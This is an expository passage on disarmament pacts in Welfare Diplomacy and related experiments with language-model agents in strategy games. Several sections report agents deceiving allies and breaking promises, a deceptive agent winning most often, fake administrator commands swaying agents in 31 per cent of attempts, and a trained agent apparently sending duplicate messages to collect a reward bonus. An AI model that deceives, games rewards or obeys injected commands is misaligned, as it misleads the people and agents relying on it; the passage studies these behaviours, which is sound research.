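If everyone waits until the last Winter to disarm, the pact needs little enforcement. Every neutral centre has a unit in it, and no single unit can dislodge another. The only tempting way to break the pact is to disarm early and collect an extra point. If a player does so in year 5 of 10, two neighbours take its two undefended centres the next year, and it finishes with 6 points instead of 11. Two players are enough to carry out this punishment, so this version of the pact is an equilibrium with as few as three players.

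An earlier pact leaves everyone who disbands undefended at the same time. When the others disband in year *k*, a raider can keep its unit and build another in its vacant home centre. It then has two centres and two units, so it earns 0 that year instead of 2. The following year, no other player has a unit to stop it, so each of its units can capture one centre. That gives it four centres, and if it then disbands one unit, it earns 3.

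By now the other players have noticed the raid, but each has only one home centre and so can build only one unit per Winter. The raider can have captured at most one of those homes, so in a six-player game at least four of the other five can build. But their new units spend the next Spring leaving home, and in some positions the raider can still hold four centres at the end of that year. It then disbands its last unit and scores 4 points, for a total of 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 over three Winters. That is one more than it would have scored under the pact, although the others take all its centres a year later.

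The raid therefore puts the raider one point ahead for exactly one year. It pays only if the game ends at that moment, which happens when *k* is *T* − 2. The same raid in a ten-year game gives these totals:

| Year everyone disarms | Each player's total under the pact | Raider's points from that year on | Raider's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 0, 3, 4, then 0 each year | 10 |
| 7 | 14 | 0, 3, 4, 0 | 13 |
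| 8 | 13 | 0, 3, 4 | 14 |
| 9 | 12 | 0, 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 9 |

If everyone disarms in year 9, the raider has only one year to conquer centres. It disbands both units in the final Winter and earns 4 points for its four centres, which just makes up for the 2 points it gave up.

A known final date often ruins cooperation, because nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round. Here the pact survives because an attacker loses points before gaining any. Suppose everyone has disarmed by year 8 and one player rebuilds a unit in the Winter of year 9. The player loses a point that year for having the unit, and in year 10 the unit can capture one centre, worth one point, so the player breaks even. The pact is most at risk in the year of disarmament, when an attacker still has a unit in the middle of the board and can add another.

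Mukobi and colleagues prove the theorem by going through the positions that a raider could reach against five opponents and finding a sufficient response to each. The proof needs at least six players, and it extends to larger games because further players only add punishers. It doesn't show that early disarmament must fail with five players or fewer.

The punishers can take everything from an offender permanently, or they can forgive it and return to the pact. Mukobi and colleagues note that forgiveness leads to higher Nash welfare but requires more skill, since the players have to rebuild trust after an attack.

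A more serious weakness is that the threat may not be credible. A Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players will carry out their plans. But punishing a raider means building units, and each unit lowers its owner's score by a point for every year it stays on the board. A player who leaves the punishing to others keeps the point and enjoys the same protection, much like the free-rider in the public goods game. Mukobi and colleagues accept that their pacts are not necessarily subgame-perfect, which would require that punishing a raider is in the punishers' interest once the raid has happened.

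Similar pacts are also only conjectured to exist on the full map, where countries start with three or four home centres and some are much easier to attack than others. Members of online Diplomacy forums were asked about the rules before any of them had played the variant. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree early and never deviate, and they expected betrayals near the end. One pointed out that a country might not need a pact. If it reached a stalemate line, a defensive position that attackers can't break, it could disband its spare units and collect points without trusting anyone.

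### When two players want the same centre

On the first toy board, it is obvious which neutral centre belongs to which player. Mukobi and colleagues then add one more player, whose home borders a neutral centre that another player's home already borders. There are now seven players and six neutral centres, and two players want the same one.

Suppose everyone disarms in year 1 of a ten-year game. Whichever of the two neighbours gets the disputed centre earns 2 points a year and finishes with 20. The other has only its home and finishes with 10. Theorem 2 states that both allocations are Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria, and that each neighbour prefers the one in which it gets the centre. (The proof again excludes three-year games.)

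If neither gives way, both order a unit into the centre every turn and neither gets in. Each then has one centre and one unit, and earns nothing. Even the player who concedes does better than that, so the situation is much like a game of Chicken.

The board has 13 centres, so the players' total over ten years is 130 points whichever neighbour wins. Agents told to maximise that total would have nothing to fight over, and would only need to avoid choosing the same centre by accident. If each agent is instead told to maximise its own points, the neighbours are in conflict, and the rules give them no easy way to settle it. If the winner could give the other 5 of its points, each would finish with 15. Mukobi and colleagues considered letting players trade points, but left this out of the game.

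They expect similar disputes on the real map. Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece are neutral centres in the Balkans, and Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can each claim some of them. A pact that doesn't settle who gets which centres could collapse even though all four countries would rather have peace.

### Joint attacks on a peaceful player

The ability to combine against a raider also lets players attack one who has kept the pact. Suppose the six players on the first toy board, A to F, agree to disarm in year 1 of a ten-year game, which would give them 20 points each. A and B secretly agree to keep their units. In the Spring of year 2, A moves into F's neutral centre. In the Fall, A moves on into F's home, and B takes the neutral centre A has left. F has no unit to resist with and no home in which to build one, so it finishes with 2 points.

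Two neighbours would make the same captures against a player who disarmed too early. A punishment differs from an unprovoked attack only in whether the victim had first broken an agreement, which the board doesn't show. The attackers keep the centres in both cases, so A and B would also profit from falsely accusing F of planning an attack.

If A and B disarm straight after the robbery, each has three centres and finishes with 28 points. C, D and E still get 20 each. F loses almost everything, but the total for all six players falls only from 120 to 118. Those two points are lost because A and B keep two units between them for one extra year. Nash welfare, by contrast, falls to about a fifth of its former value.

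Theorem 1 doesn't rule out A and B robbing F together, because it covers only one deviator at a time. But A and B gain from the robbery only if C, D and E let them disarm early. If those three might rebuild and attack, A and B can't safely disarm. If each has to keep one unit until the last Winter, it earns 1 point in the first year, 2 in each of the next eight and 3 in the last. That adds up to 20, the same as under the pact.

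But the bystanders have lost nothing, and every unit they build lowers their score. They also have less help, because with F gone only five players can act, fewer than the proof of Theorem 1 requires.

### Agreements that groups can't profitably break

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who, as in Diplomacy, can discuss their plans freely but can't bind themselves. Any agreement between such players has to be self-enforcing. It must be a Nash equilibrium, but that isn't enough, because a group of players may find a different plan that makes all its members better off.

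A strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959, requires that no group of any size can gain by deviating together. In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, Moreno and Wooders (1996) use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why this condition is too strict. Mutual defection fails it because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. But the switch wouldn't last, because each player would then go back to defecting. A joint deviation that its own members would abandon is a poor reason to call the original agreement unstable.

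Bernheim and colleagues therefore count only self-enforcing deviations. A group's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group, including the group of all players, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits every member. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof, so a coalition-proof agreement can still be bad for everyone.

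Whether the pact on the toy board is coalition-proof depends on whether A and B can trust each other to carry out their plan to rob F. If A could profit by keeping its unit and seizing B's centres once B had disarmed, the plan would not be self-enforcing and so would not count against the pact. But if C, D and E would punish A for that betrayal, A has a reason to keep its word. Joint punishment, which was supposed to protect F, would then help sustain the agreement to rob F. Theorem 1 does not establish that any of the pacts is coalition-proof.

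If A and B share a score, neither has a reason to abandon their best joint plan, as in the majority game. For this pair, there is then no difference between a joint deviation and a self-enforcing one, so the pact has to withstand the best attack they can make together.

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Neither 1 nor 2 can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but if they switch to tails together, they both win. The game's other Nash equilibria are not coalition-proof for a similar reason.

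Moreno and Wooders find a stable agreement by letting players coordinate on a random signal. Players 1 and 2 both choose heads or both choose tails, with equal probability, and player 3 chooses at random. All three then break even on average, and no player or group can do better by deviating. The agreement works only if player 3 can't see the signal. Otherwise, player 3 would choose the opposite side and win every time.

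*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) extends coalition-proof equilibrium to games with a fixed end date, like Welfare Diplomacy, and to markets where firms choose how much to produce, like the three-firm market.

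## What language models did when scored on welfare points

The pact on the toy board holds because the other players rearm and attack anyone who breaks it. Mukobi and colleagues also had language models play Welfare Diplomacy on the full map. The best models soon made peace and disarmed, but did little to defend themselves when another player attacked.

### Six models from 2023

The experiments used three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained as a chat assistant), two Anthropic models (Claude 2.0 and the smaller Claude Instant 1.2) and Meta's Llama 2. Much stronger models have since replaced all six. In the main experiments, one model played all seven countries (self-play), and each country had its own score. A game lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Most games used more than three million tokens, the word fragments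 that a model reads and writes, which limited Mukobi and colleagues to five games per condition.

Their main measure is the seventh root of Nash welfare, calculated from each country's average points per year.

The upper benchmark is a fixed plan in which the countries divide the neutral centres peacefully in the first year and then disband every unit. Six countries get five centres each and Italy gets four, so the plan scores about 4.84 points per country per year. The lower benchmark is a player that picks its orders at random. It can still earn points, presumably because it sometimes disbands units and rarely organises a successful attack.

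GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare, and Claude 2.0 also beat random play. Many of the other models did no better than random play, and Claude Instant came last. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 reduced their armies steadily over the game, while Llama 2 captured no neutral centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding and rebuilding units. Every model ended up with fewer centres than the fixed plan would have given it.

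Mukobi and colleagues print the position from one ten-year game in autumn 1903, after two Winters:

| Country | Points so far | Centres | Units | Points per Winter if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Russia | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Turkey | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Italy | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| England | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The countries had cut their units from 22 to 12 and earned 26 points in total, while the fixed plan would have earned 68. If nothing changed, they would earn 16 points a year out of a possible 34. The remaining units account for 12 of the missing 18 points, and six unclaimed neutral centres account for the other 6.

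France had units next to two of those centres, Spain and Portugal, and could have taken both that same turn. Instead it kept its army in Marseilles and announced that its fleet would sail to the North Atlantic. Nobody owned either centre, and each would have earned France a point in each of the eight remaining Winters, 16 points in all. Some of the apparent restraint in this game was therefore a failure to collect points from unowned centres.

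### What the agents promised each other

In one game, GPT-4 played Italy and sent three messages in the first turn. It proposed peaceful coexistence to everyone, a non-aggression pact to Austria and a demilitarised border to France. Unlike the pact on the toy board, the messages contained no date for disarmament, no limit on units and no penalty for breaking the agreement.

Mukobi and colleagues read five of GPT-4's games closely and found the same pattern in each. The agents took neutral centres, soon began to disband units and never rearmed. They very rarely tried to enter a province that another country occupied. They did not consider attacks in their private reasoning or propose alliances against a third country in their messages. In one game, Russia kept its units in the first Winter because it had neighbours on several sides, but every country in all five games eventually started to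 disarm. The human players who commented on the rules had expected little disarmament so early.

The agents also hardly bargained. In one game, Austria announced that it would move towards Serbia and Bulgaria, and Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too. Austria then said it would go to Serbia and support Turkey's move. Bulgaria was worth up to ten points over the game, and Austria gave it up without asking for anything in return, such as a promise to leave Greece to Austria. Agents that concede so readily never face the harder problem of both sides refusing to give up the same centre.

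The same model behaved less peacefully in standard Diplomacy, where conquest wins the game. As England, GPT-4 planned to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible attack. As Austria, it assured Russia that it was leaving Galicia to create a demilitarised zone, while moving that army into Ukraine and another into Galicia. Germany and England allied against France, and Germany described its attack on the French port of Brest as defensive. GPT-4 could therefore deceive and form alliances, though it did neither in the five Welfare Diplomacy games.

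Players captured centres from one another at a much higher rate in standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy. Mukobi and colleagues use this rate as a rough measure of how much a game encourages behaviour that undermines cooperation. Even in standard Diplomacy, however, GPT-4's games had far less conflict than typical games between people. The agents in standard Diplomacy also had a different prompt, without the welfare rules or the accompanying advice, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the rules and the prompt.

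Nash welfare was also significantly lower when the agents couldn't communicate, and it tended to rise with the number of message rounds. The agents produced valid replies and legal orders about equally well with and without messages, so the messages probably helped them coordinate.

### Rules, instructions and the models' own tendencies

In theory, telling an agent that it is not trying to get more points than the others matters a great deal. If all seven countries disband one unit, each gains a point. This helps an agent that cares only about its own score, but an agent that wants to beat the others gains nothing, because its lead stays the same and it has fewer units to defend itself with.

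Besides stating the objective, the prompt suggests specific actions. One passage says that a country with strong peaceful alliances might benefit from disbanding some units, though it also warns that a country needs some military power to enforce agreements and defend itself. The instructions for writing messages give "demilitarizing location X" as an example of a deal. Italy may have been following this example when it proposed a demilitarised border in its first message to France.

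Mukobi and colleagues tested eleven changes to the prompt, most of which removed one element. One removed the passage about disarmament and defence, another removed the guidance on messages, and a third renamed the points "Oppression Points". Because of limited resources, they ran the full set only on Claude Instant, the model with the lowest Nash welfare. Some changes raised its welfare, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused it less, but it never reached the level of random play. Claude Instant is a poor test of whether the prompt promotes peace, because its welfare was already so low that it could not fall much. They also tried some of the changes on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, where welfare either fell or stayed the same.

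None of the eleven changes removed the instruction not to try to get the most points, so the experiments can't show how much of the peace depended on it. A direct test would delete that instruction and leave everything else unchanged. A second test could keep the rules but tell each agent to finish ahead of the others.

Some of the agents' behaviour suggests that the models' own tendencies also mattered. In one game against an attacker, Austria noted that it had the second-highest total and wanted to remain competitive with France, the leader. It was still treating the game as a contest, despite the instruction. Yet in the same turn it disbanded its last unit, even though the attacker was taking its neighbours' centres. GPT-4 was also fairly peaceful in standard Diplomacy, where neither the rules nor the prompt rewarded disarmament. Training as a helpful, agreeable assistant might explain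 this.

### Measuring what an attacker can gain

Self-play shows how a model treats copies of itself, all of which may share its peaceful habits. To find out what happens when somebody doesn't, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters. An exploiter follows a fixed schedule:

1. It plays as an ordinary GPT-4 agent, so it sends the usual peaceful messages and disarms with the others.
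2. When the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years if that comes sooner, it switches to a program trained to play standard Diplomacy without messages, and starts to conquer.
3. When an exploiter holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it goes back to playing as GPT-4, disbands its units and collects points.

In the 1903 position above, Germany had two units and the other countries had ten in total, so a German exploiter would already have been attacking. The researchers first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but that worked much worse than the specialised program.

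They measure exploitability with the formula

$$E = \max_{C \in \mathcal{C}^k}\;\min_{i \in C}\;\bigl(u_i^{\text{exploit}} - u_i^{\text{peace}}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}^k$ is the list of tested groups of *k* exploiters, and $C$ is one of them. The term $u_i^{\text{exploit}}$ is country *i*'s result when the members of $C$ exploit the rest, and $u_i^{\text{peace}}$ is the same country's average over the five ordinary games. The formula finds the smallest gain by any member of each group, then takes the largest of these values. The result is positive only if every member of at least one group gains from exploiting.

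A single exploiter profited at the others' expense, so the agents' peace was not a Nash equilibrium. With two exploiters, the measure fell, even though the pair conquered more of the map. Suppose each country earns 20 points in peace and a lone exploiter earns 50, a gain of 30. Two exploiters might earn 45 and 26, for gains of 25 and 6. The measure would then drop from 30 to 6, although the pair's combined gain is 31 and the other five countries are worse off than before.

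The lower figure therefore doesn't mean the agents defend better against two attackers. It is the right measure for exploiters with separate scores, since each joins in only if it gains by doing so. If the two shared a score, their combined gain would be what mattered, and they would attack even if one of them ended up with less than it had in peace.

The estimates are also rough. Mukobi and colleagues played only one game with each set of exploiters, so choosing the best result from five sets tends to favour a lucky game. But they tested only one kind of exploiter, and a better one might gain more. For the weaker models, some of the measured gain may reflect GPT-4's better play, because the exploiter plays as GPT-4 in its peaceful phases, while the comparison score comes from games in which the weaker model played that country.

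### Attacks that the agents noticed

Germany was the exploiter in one of the exploiters' most successful games. By spring 1905 it had taken one of England's home centres and built three new units. England had no units left, but in its private reasoning it praised Germany for "upholding non-aggression pacts". France, with only one unit, noted that Germany had expanded into England and hoped Germany would keep its commitment to peace. France then told Germany it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing, and didn't ask any other country for help.

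By the following Winter, Germany had also taken a home centre from France. Austria disbanded its last unit that Winter. It wrote that Germany's aggression was worrying and that disbanding was risky, but it trusted its alliances with Italy and Turkey.

Disbanding a unit under threat can make sense for an agent with its own score. Keeping the unit until the last Winter, in 1910, would have lost Austria five points, the same number it would have lost by the end if it had lost a centre in 1906. So the unit was worth keeping only if Austria could expect it to save more than one centre, and a single unit can't hold out against a well-supported attack. Several countries rearming together would have had a better chance, but the agents didn't plan this.

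France and Russia were the exploiters in another game. In autumn 1905, Germany recognised that both were acting aggressively but reasoned that its allies would provide enough support if the two attacked. It left Munich unoccupied, and France took it. Germany still didn't organise a defence with its allies in the following turns. Meanwhile, Russia drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest. Austria wrote to Russia that the move was unexpected but that "we can continue our peaceful coexistence", and disbanded its fleet in Trieste. A year later, Russia had captured all of Turkey's centres. In its private reasoning, Turkey still claimed that it had "maximized my welfare points by disbanding all of my units".

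Mukobi and colleagues call the agents "extremely dovish and credulous". England was credulous because it mistook an attacker for a peaceful player. Austria was dovish because it disbanded units despite recognizing the danger. Germany made a different mistake in the second game, when it recognized the threat and had a plan but never carried it out. Better information about the attacks would have helped Austria and Germany little.

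The prompts may have made it harder for the agents to take attacks seriously. In the sample prompt from 1903, the model's own summaries of earlier messages consist largely of countries assuring one another of their commitment to peace. When an attack comes, the agent reads about it next to two years of such assurances. One of the eleven prompt changes removed the summaries, but the published results cover only self-play, so they don't show whether the agents would defend themselves better without the summaries.

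All these agents were supposed to maximise their own points, so a shared score can't explain why they failed to respond to rivals. An agent that also counted the attacker's points would have a reason to tolerate some losses, because the attacker gains as many points from a captured centre as the agent loses.

### Later games with newer models

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of six strategy games for testing language-model agents, reused the Diplomacy prompts from the 2023 study. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model played ten matches in each scenario against either built-in programs or GPT-4o-mini, not against copies of itself. The paper describes the goal of Diplomacy as controlling 18 centres, as in the standard game, but in the games it prints, the agents reason about maximising Welfare Points.

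GPT-4o scored highest on both social reasoning (83.3) and team collaboration (34.3). These scores are weak evidence of how models did in Welfare Diplomacy in particular, because Tang and colleagues combine the results with those from Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. For Diplomacy, the social reasoning score depends on how often a player betrays others. Their printed formula gives every measure a positive weight, so more betrayal would raise the score unless they reverse the measure first. They also don't specify whether the betrayal rate is a share of diplomatic actions or of all actions.

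The individual games are more informative. In one, Turkey made a pact with Austria and disbanded a unit in each of the first two Winters. By the end of 1904, the countries had stopped talking and were building units. Tang and colleagues argue that Turkey still kept disarming, and suggest that it failed to use what it had seen. Part of their evidence is that Turkey's points kept rising, but a country with more centres than units earns points every Winter, whether or not it disbands anything. Turkey had three centres and one unit after the second Winter, so it would have earned two more points in the third by doing nothing. It earned one, so it had either lost a centre or added a unit.

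In another game, an agent with armies in Berlin and Kiel did respond to an attack. After Russian aggression in 1904, it decided that complete demilitarisation was "no longer feasible". It agreed with France, Austria and England to rebuild, and planned a joint counter-offensive to retake Budapest. The GPT-4 agents failed to organise this kind of response in 2023. But this is a single example, and the benchmark does not measure exploitability, which would show how common such responses are.

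*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* reports results from 2026 in which seven copies of Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, played four-year games with five rounds of messages per turn and five runs per setting. The prompt again told each agent to maximise its own points and not to try to outscore the others. Nash welfare was higher when the agents could exchange meaningful messages than when they sent nothing or random text. The effect of communication seen in 2023 therefore also appears with a much newer model.

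In some games, three countries used German, French or Arabic while the other four used English, and a translation program passed messages between the two groups. It sometimes translated "disarmament" as "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts between units (a correlation of 0.34), but the errors had almost no correlation with welfare. Welfare also stayed fairly stable across languages and translation programs, while the number of conflicts varied. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the agents could usually recover from a misunderstanding when everyone wanted peace. The study didn't include exploiters, so it doesn't show whether the newer agents deal any better with a player who wants something else.

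The Gemma agents bargained in more detail. In one game, Turkey and Austria agreed in the first turn to divide the Balkans. Turkey would take Bulgaria and Greece, and Austria would take Serbia and Rumania. By the end of the year, Austria had taken both of its centres and Turkey had taken Greece. They then agreed on a "frozen border", and each announced that it would stay at three units. The seven countries owned 32 of the 34 centres after one year, compared with 28 after two years in the 2023 example.

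This agreement also shows why it matters that Mukobi and colleagues didn't measure cooperation and collusion separately, a limitation they acknowledge. Nash welfare falls both when several countries combine against one and when one country plays badly. Their pairs of exploiters don't test collusion either, because the researchers didn't design them to work together and chose countries that were not neighbours.

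Russia and Italy could also have claimed some of the four Balkan centres that Turkey and Austria divided between themselves. If the agreement denied them a share, it benefited its members at outsiders' expense. But Russia took Sweden and finished the year with five centres, as many as Austria, and Italy took Tunis and finished with four, as many as Turkey. Finding out whether Russia or Italy lost anything would require replaying the game without the agreement.

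## Pacts and truces between agents whose goals conflict

Peace in Welfare Diplomacy can benefit every country, even though each agent has its own score. Language-model agents also make pacts in games that only one player can win, and they keep most of their promises not to attack. These pacts often help their members beat other players, so a pact that holds may still harm those outside it.

### Promises in standard Diplomacy

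Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general-purpose language models play standard Diplomacy, in which the first player to reach 18 supply centres wins. In the main test, one model played France in twenty games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Players had three rounds of messages in each negotiation phase, and the games stopped in the game year 1925. The models, which included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi-K2, date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

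For four of the models, Duffy and colleagues tracked France's promises over eight games each. They did not count alliances directly. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them.

| Model playing France | Non-aggression pacts as a share of its promises | Non-aggression pacts broken | Non-interference promises broken | Joint attacks broken | Support promises broken |
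|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 28% | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13% | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Promises not to attack or not to interfere made up more than half of the total for every model except Kimi-K2, which mostly promised joint attacks. Gemini broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Little of that gap comes from the types of promises they made. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48 per cent.

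Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would restrict them most. But France can keep a non-aggression pact by leaving its units where they are, which models often do, so some of the apparent loyalty is probably inertia. With the basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 59 per cent of the time. A support promise requires a correctly written order that matches the partner's move. The models often get these orders wrong, and a failure to act counts as a broken promise, so some of the apparent betrayals are probably mistakes. The check for broken promises also covers only the next set of orders, so a pact that France breaks a year later counts as kept.

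Pacts may also hold back the players who keep them. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), gives o3 an average score of 41.2 and Kimi-K2 40.6, on a scale that combines years survived, centres held and a bonus for an early win. The other countries liked o3 much better than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. When Duffy and colleagues removed the messages, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points. They think this suggests that good relations had made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. It could equally mean that Kimi-K2 gained more from talking.

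In every model except Claude Opus 4, agents with more centres rated their relations with the other countries as worse. This is reasonable in a game where a player has to take the last few centres from others.

A distrusted agent could sometimes win others over, but rarely by argument. In a separate test, Mistral-Small played all the other countries, which regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one phase of messages to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy almost never worked. Sincere apologies and lies both did much better, and lies succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts. Fake administrator commands telling the recipient to obey succeeded in 31 per cent.

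### Treaties in an agent trained to win

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on standard Diplomacy through repeated play. The model gained a point of reward for each centre it took and lost one for each centre it gave up. It also received a small bonus for holding more centres than it started with and 0.02 points for each message it sent during a movement phase. Its reward did not include the other countries' results.

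To find out how the agent's behaviour changed, Yan and colleagues fed its transcripts into a second model and used a sparse autoencoder to split that model's internal activity into recognisable features. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training. One resulting hypothesis was that the agent increasingly proposed formal non-aggression pacts in the language of treaties.

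The evidence for that trend is weak. Yan and colleagues showed people two short excerpts and asked which came from later in training. People who read the treaty hypothesis first chose correctly 33 per cent of the time, 15 percentage points less often than without it. There were only about fifteen answers per hypothesis, so this doesn't refute the trend either. People who read another hypothesis, that the agent increasingly proposed peace just before attacking, chose correctly 25 per cent of the time.

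A rise in treaties wouldn't show that they help an agent win, because the agent also learned to send duplicate messages, apparently to collect the message bonus. A better test is whether an untrained agent improves when its prompt recommends treaties. Yan and colleagues gave France a prompt that recommended ten behaviours, including formal non-aggression pacts, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. But they didn't test any of the ten separately, and the other nine included ultimatums, risky openings and a focus on attacking Germany. The reported significance test is also consistent with twenty games per condition, but the paper describes ten, which would make the result borderline.

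Nothing here links the treaties themselves to winning, but the examples in the prompt suggest how they might help. All three are messages to Russia or Turkey, which lie far from France, and one describes the two empires as "geographically distant". France gives up almost nothing by making peace with Turkey and is then free to fight Germany. If such a pact contributes to winning, it probably does so by harming the neighbours it leaves out.

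### Deals between players with secret objectives

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a conquest game based on Risk. It is simpler than Diplomacy, where a model can lose because it misunderstands the map, and is designed to put more weight on negotiation. Four players fight over 12 territories, most of which belong to one of four regions. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions on opposite corners of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they own or border. They can make deals, but the game does not enforce them. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages, and it may also place up to two of its troops on another player's land as support.

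The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and played in 1,136 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. Each prompt contained the agent's objective and a reminder that only one player could win. It also encouraged the agent to use a tool, which O'Neill and colleagues named "collude", to form alliances and propose mutually beneficial deals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents would seek pacts without encouragement.

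With that encouragement, 94 per cent of the agents' conversations ended in a deal, compared with about 74 per cent for human players in the same starting positions. A deal typically combined two or more agreements, such as a non-aggression pact and a promise of troops. The agents kept about 70 per cent of their agreements and the humans about 65 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agents accepted two-thirds of deals without a counteroffer and promised troops six times as often as the humans.

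A judge model that read the agents' private reasoning found deception in 20 per cent of conversations. In one game, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue broke an agreement, Yellow pretended to forgive it, used Blue's troops, and then attacked Blue to win.

O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent at a time:

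| Change to one agent | Win rate | Agreements it kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 71% |
| It cannot negotiate | 12.3% | – |
| It keeps to a single partner | 16.7% | 77% |
| It asks for more favourable terms | 30.9% | 64% |
| It asks for more troops | 30.9% | 70% |
| It deceives when necessary | 32.7% | 62% |

When one agent couldn't negotiate but its three rivals could still make deals with one another, that agent's win rate fell by almost half. Its rivals won the games it would otherwise have won, so the drop is a fairly direct measure of how much pacts between some players hurt the one they exclude.

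Keeping to a single partner made an agent more reliable and much more honest, with deception in only 7 per cent of its conversations. It seemed to win less often, though this difference could be chance. The deceptive agent won most often. Its gain came from the other three agents, which still agreed to almost everything, and four agents with the same prompt couldn't all win a third of the games.

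### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, removed the map altogether. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each agent, from best to worst:

1. it attacks while the other does nothing;
2. neither attacks;
3. both attack;
4. it does nothing while the other attacks.

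The prompt gives no numbers and doesn't tell the agent to maximise anything, so it only implies that each agent should pursue its own score. Agents read that the number of periods is unknown, although the program always stops after ten. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third player, announcing exactly ten periods, or letting the two agents send public messages. Each of four models played twenty games per condition. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

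| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players with messages | Two players, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 30 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 65 | 81.3 | 42.5 | 100 |

Results vary as much between models as between conditions. Under the same two-player rules, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet went to war in none.

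Some increase is expected with three players, because the extra player is one more who might attack. But individual agents also became more aggressive. In the two-player games, 79 of the 160 players (49 per cent) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) in the three-player games. In about half of the three-player wars, all three attacked at once, so two players rarely combined against a third. The agents couldn't communicate, which would have made such a coalition hard to arrange.

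When agents knew which period was the last, war broke out in every game, usually in the first period. Several agents explained this by backward induction, reasoning that both sides would attack in the last period, so there was no reason to wait in the period before, and so on back to the start. Gemini concluded that attacking immediately was the only rational strategy. Whether that is right depends on payoffs the prompt didn't specify. Suppose that in each period an agent earns 3 points for attacking a peaceful opponent, 2 if both stay peaceful, 1 if both attack, and 0 if it is attacked while peaceful. Points add up, and nobody earns anything after a war. In period 10, both attack and get 1. In period 9, an agent with a peaceful opponent gets 3 by attacking, but waiting also gives it 3 in total, 2 in that period and 1 in the next. In earlier periods, waiting is strictly better. Nine peaceful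 periods followed by a war are therefore an equilibrium. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 instead of 3, attacking in period 9 is better than waiting, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both agents attack in period 1.

When agents could exchange messages, the share of players that attacked fell from 49 to 26 per cent, and most of the remaining wars had one attacker and one victim. Chupilkin writes that an agent can read the other's messages only from the next period onwards, but 33 of the 34 wars in this condition began in period 1, before either side could have read a pledge. If this description is accurate, the agents were already more peaceful before they read any messages, because they expected to be able to talk or because the prompt mentioned messages.

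The messages may have helped to maintain peace once it had survived the first period. GPT-5 Mini asked for the same pledge every time, and Sonnet congratulated its partner on their "perfect cooperation". GPT-5 tried to design a rule under which either side would announce an attack one period ahead, so that both could attack together. The rule isn't self-enforcing, because an agent gets the best outcome by attacking without warning and only the third-best by giving notice.

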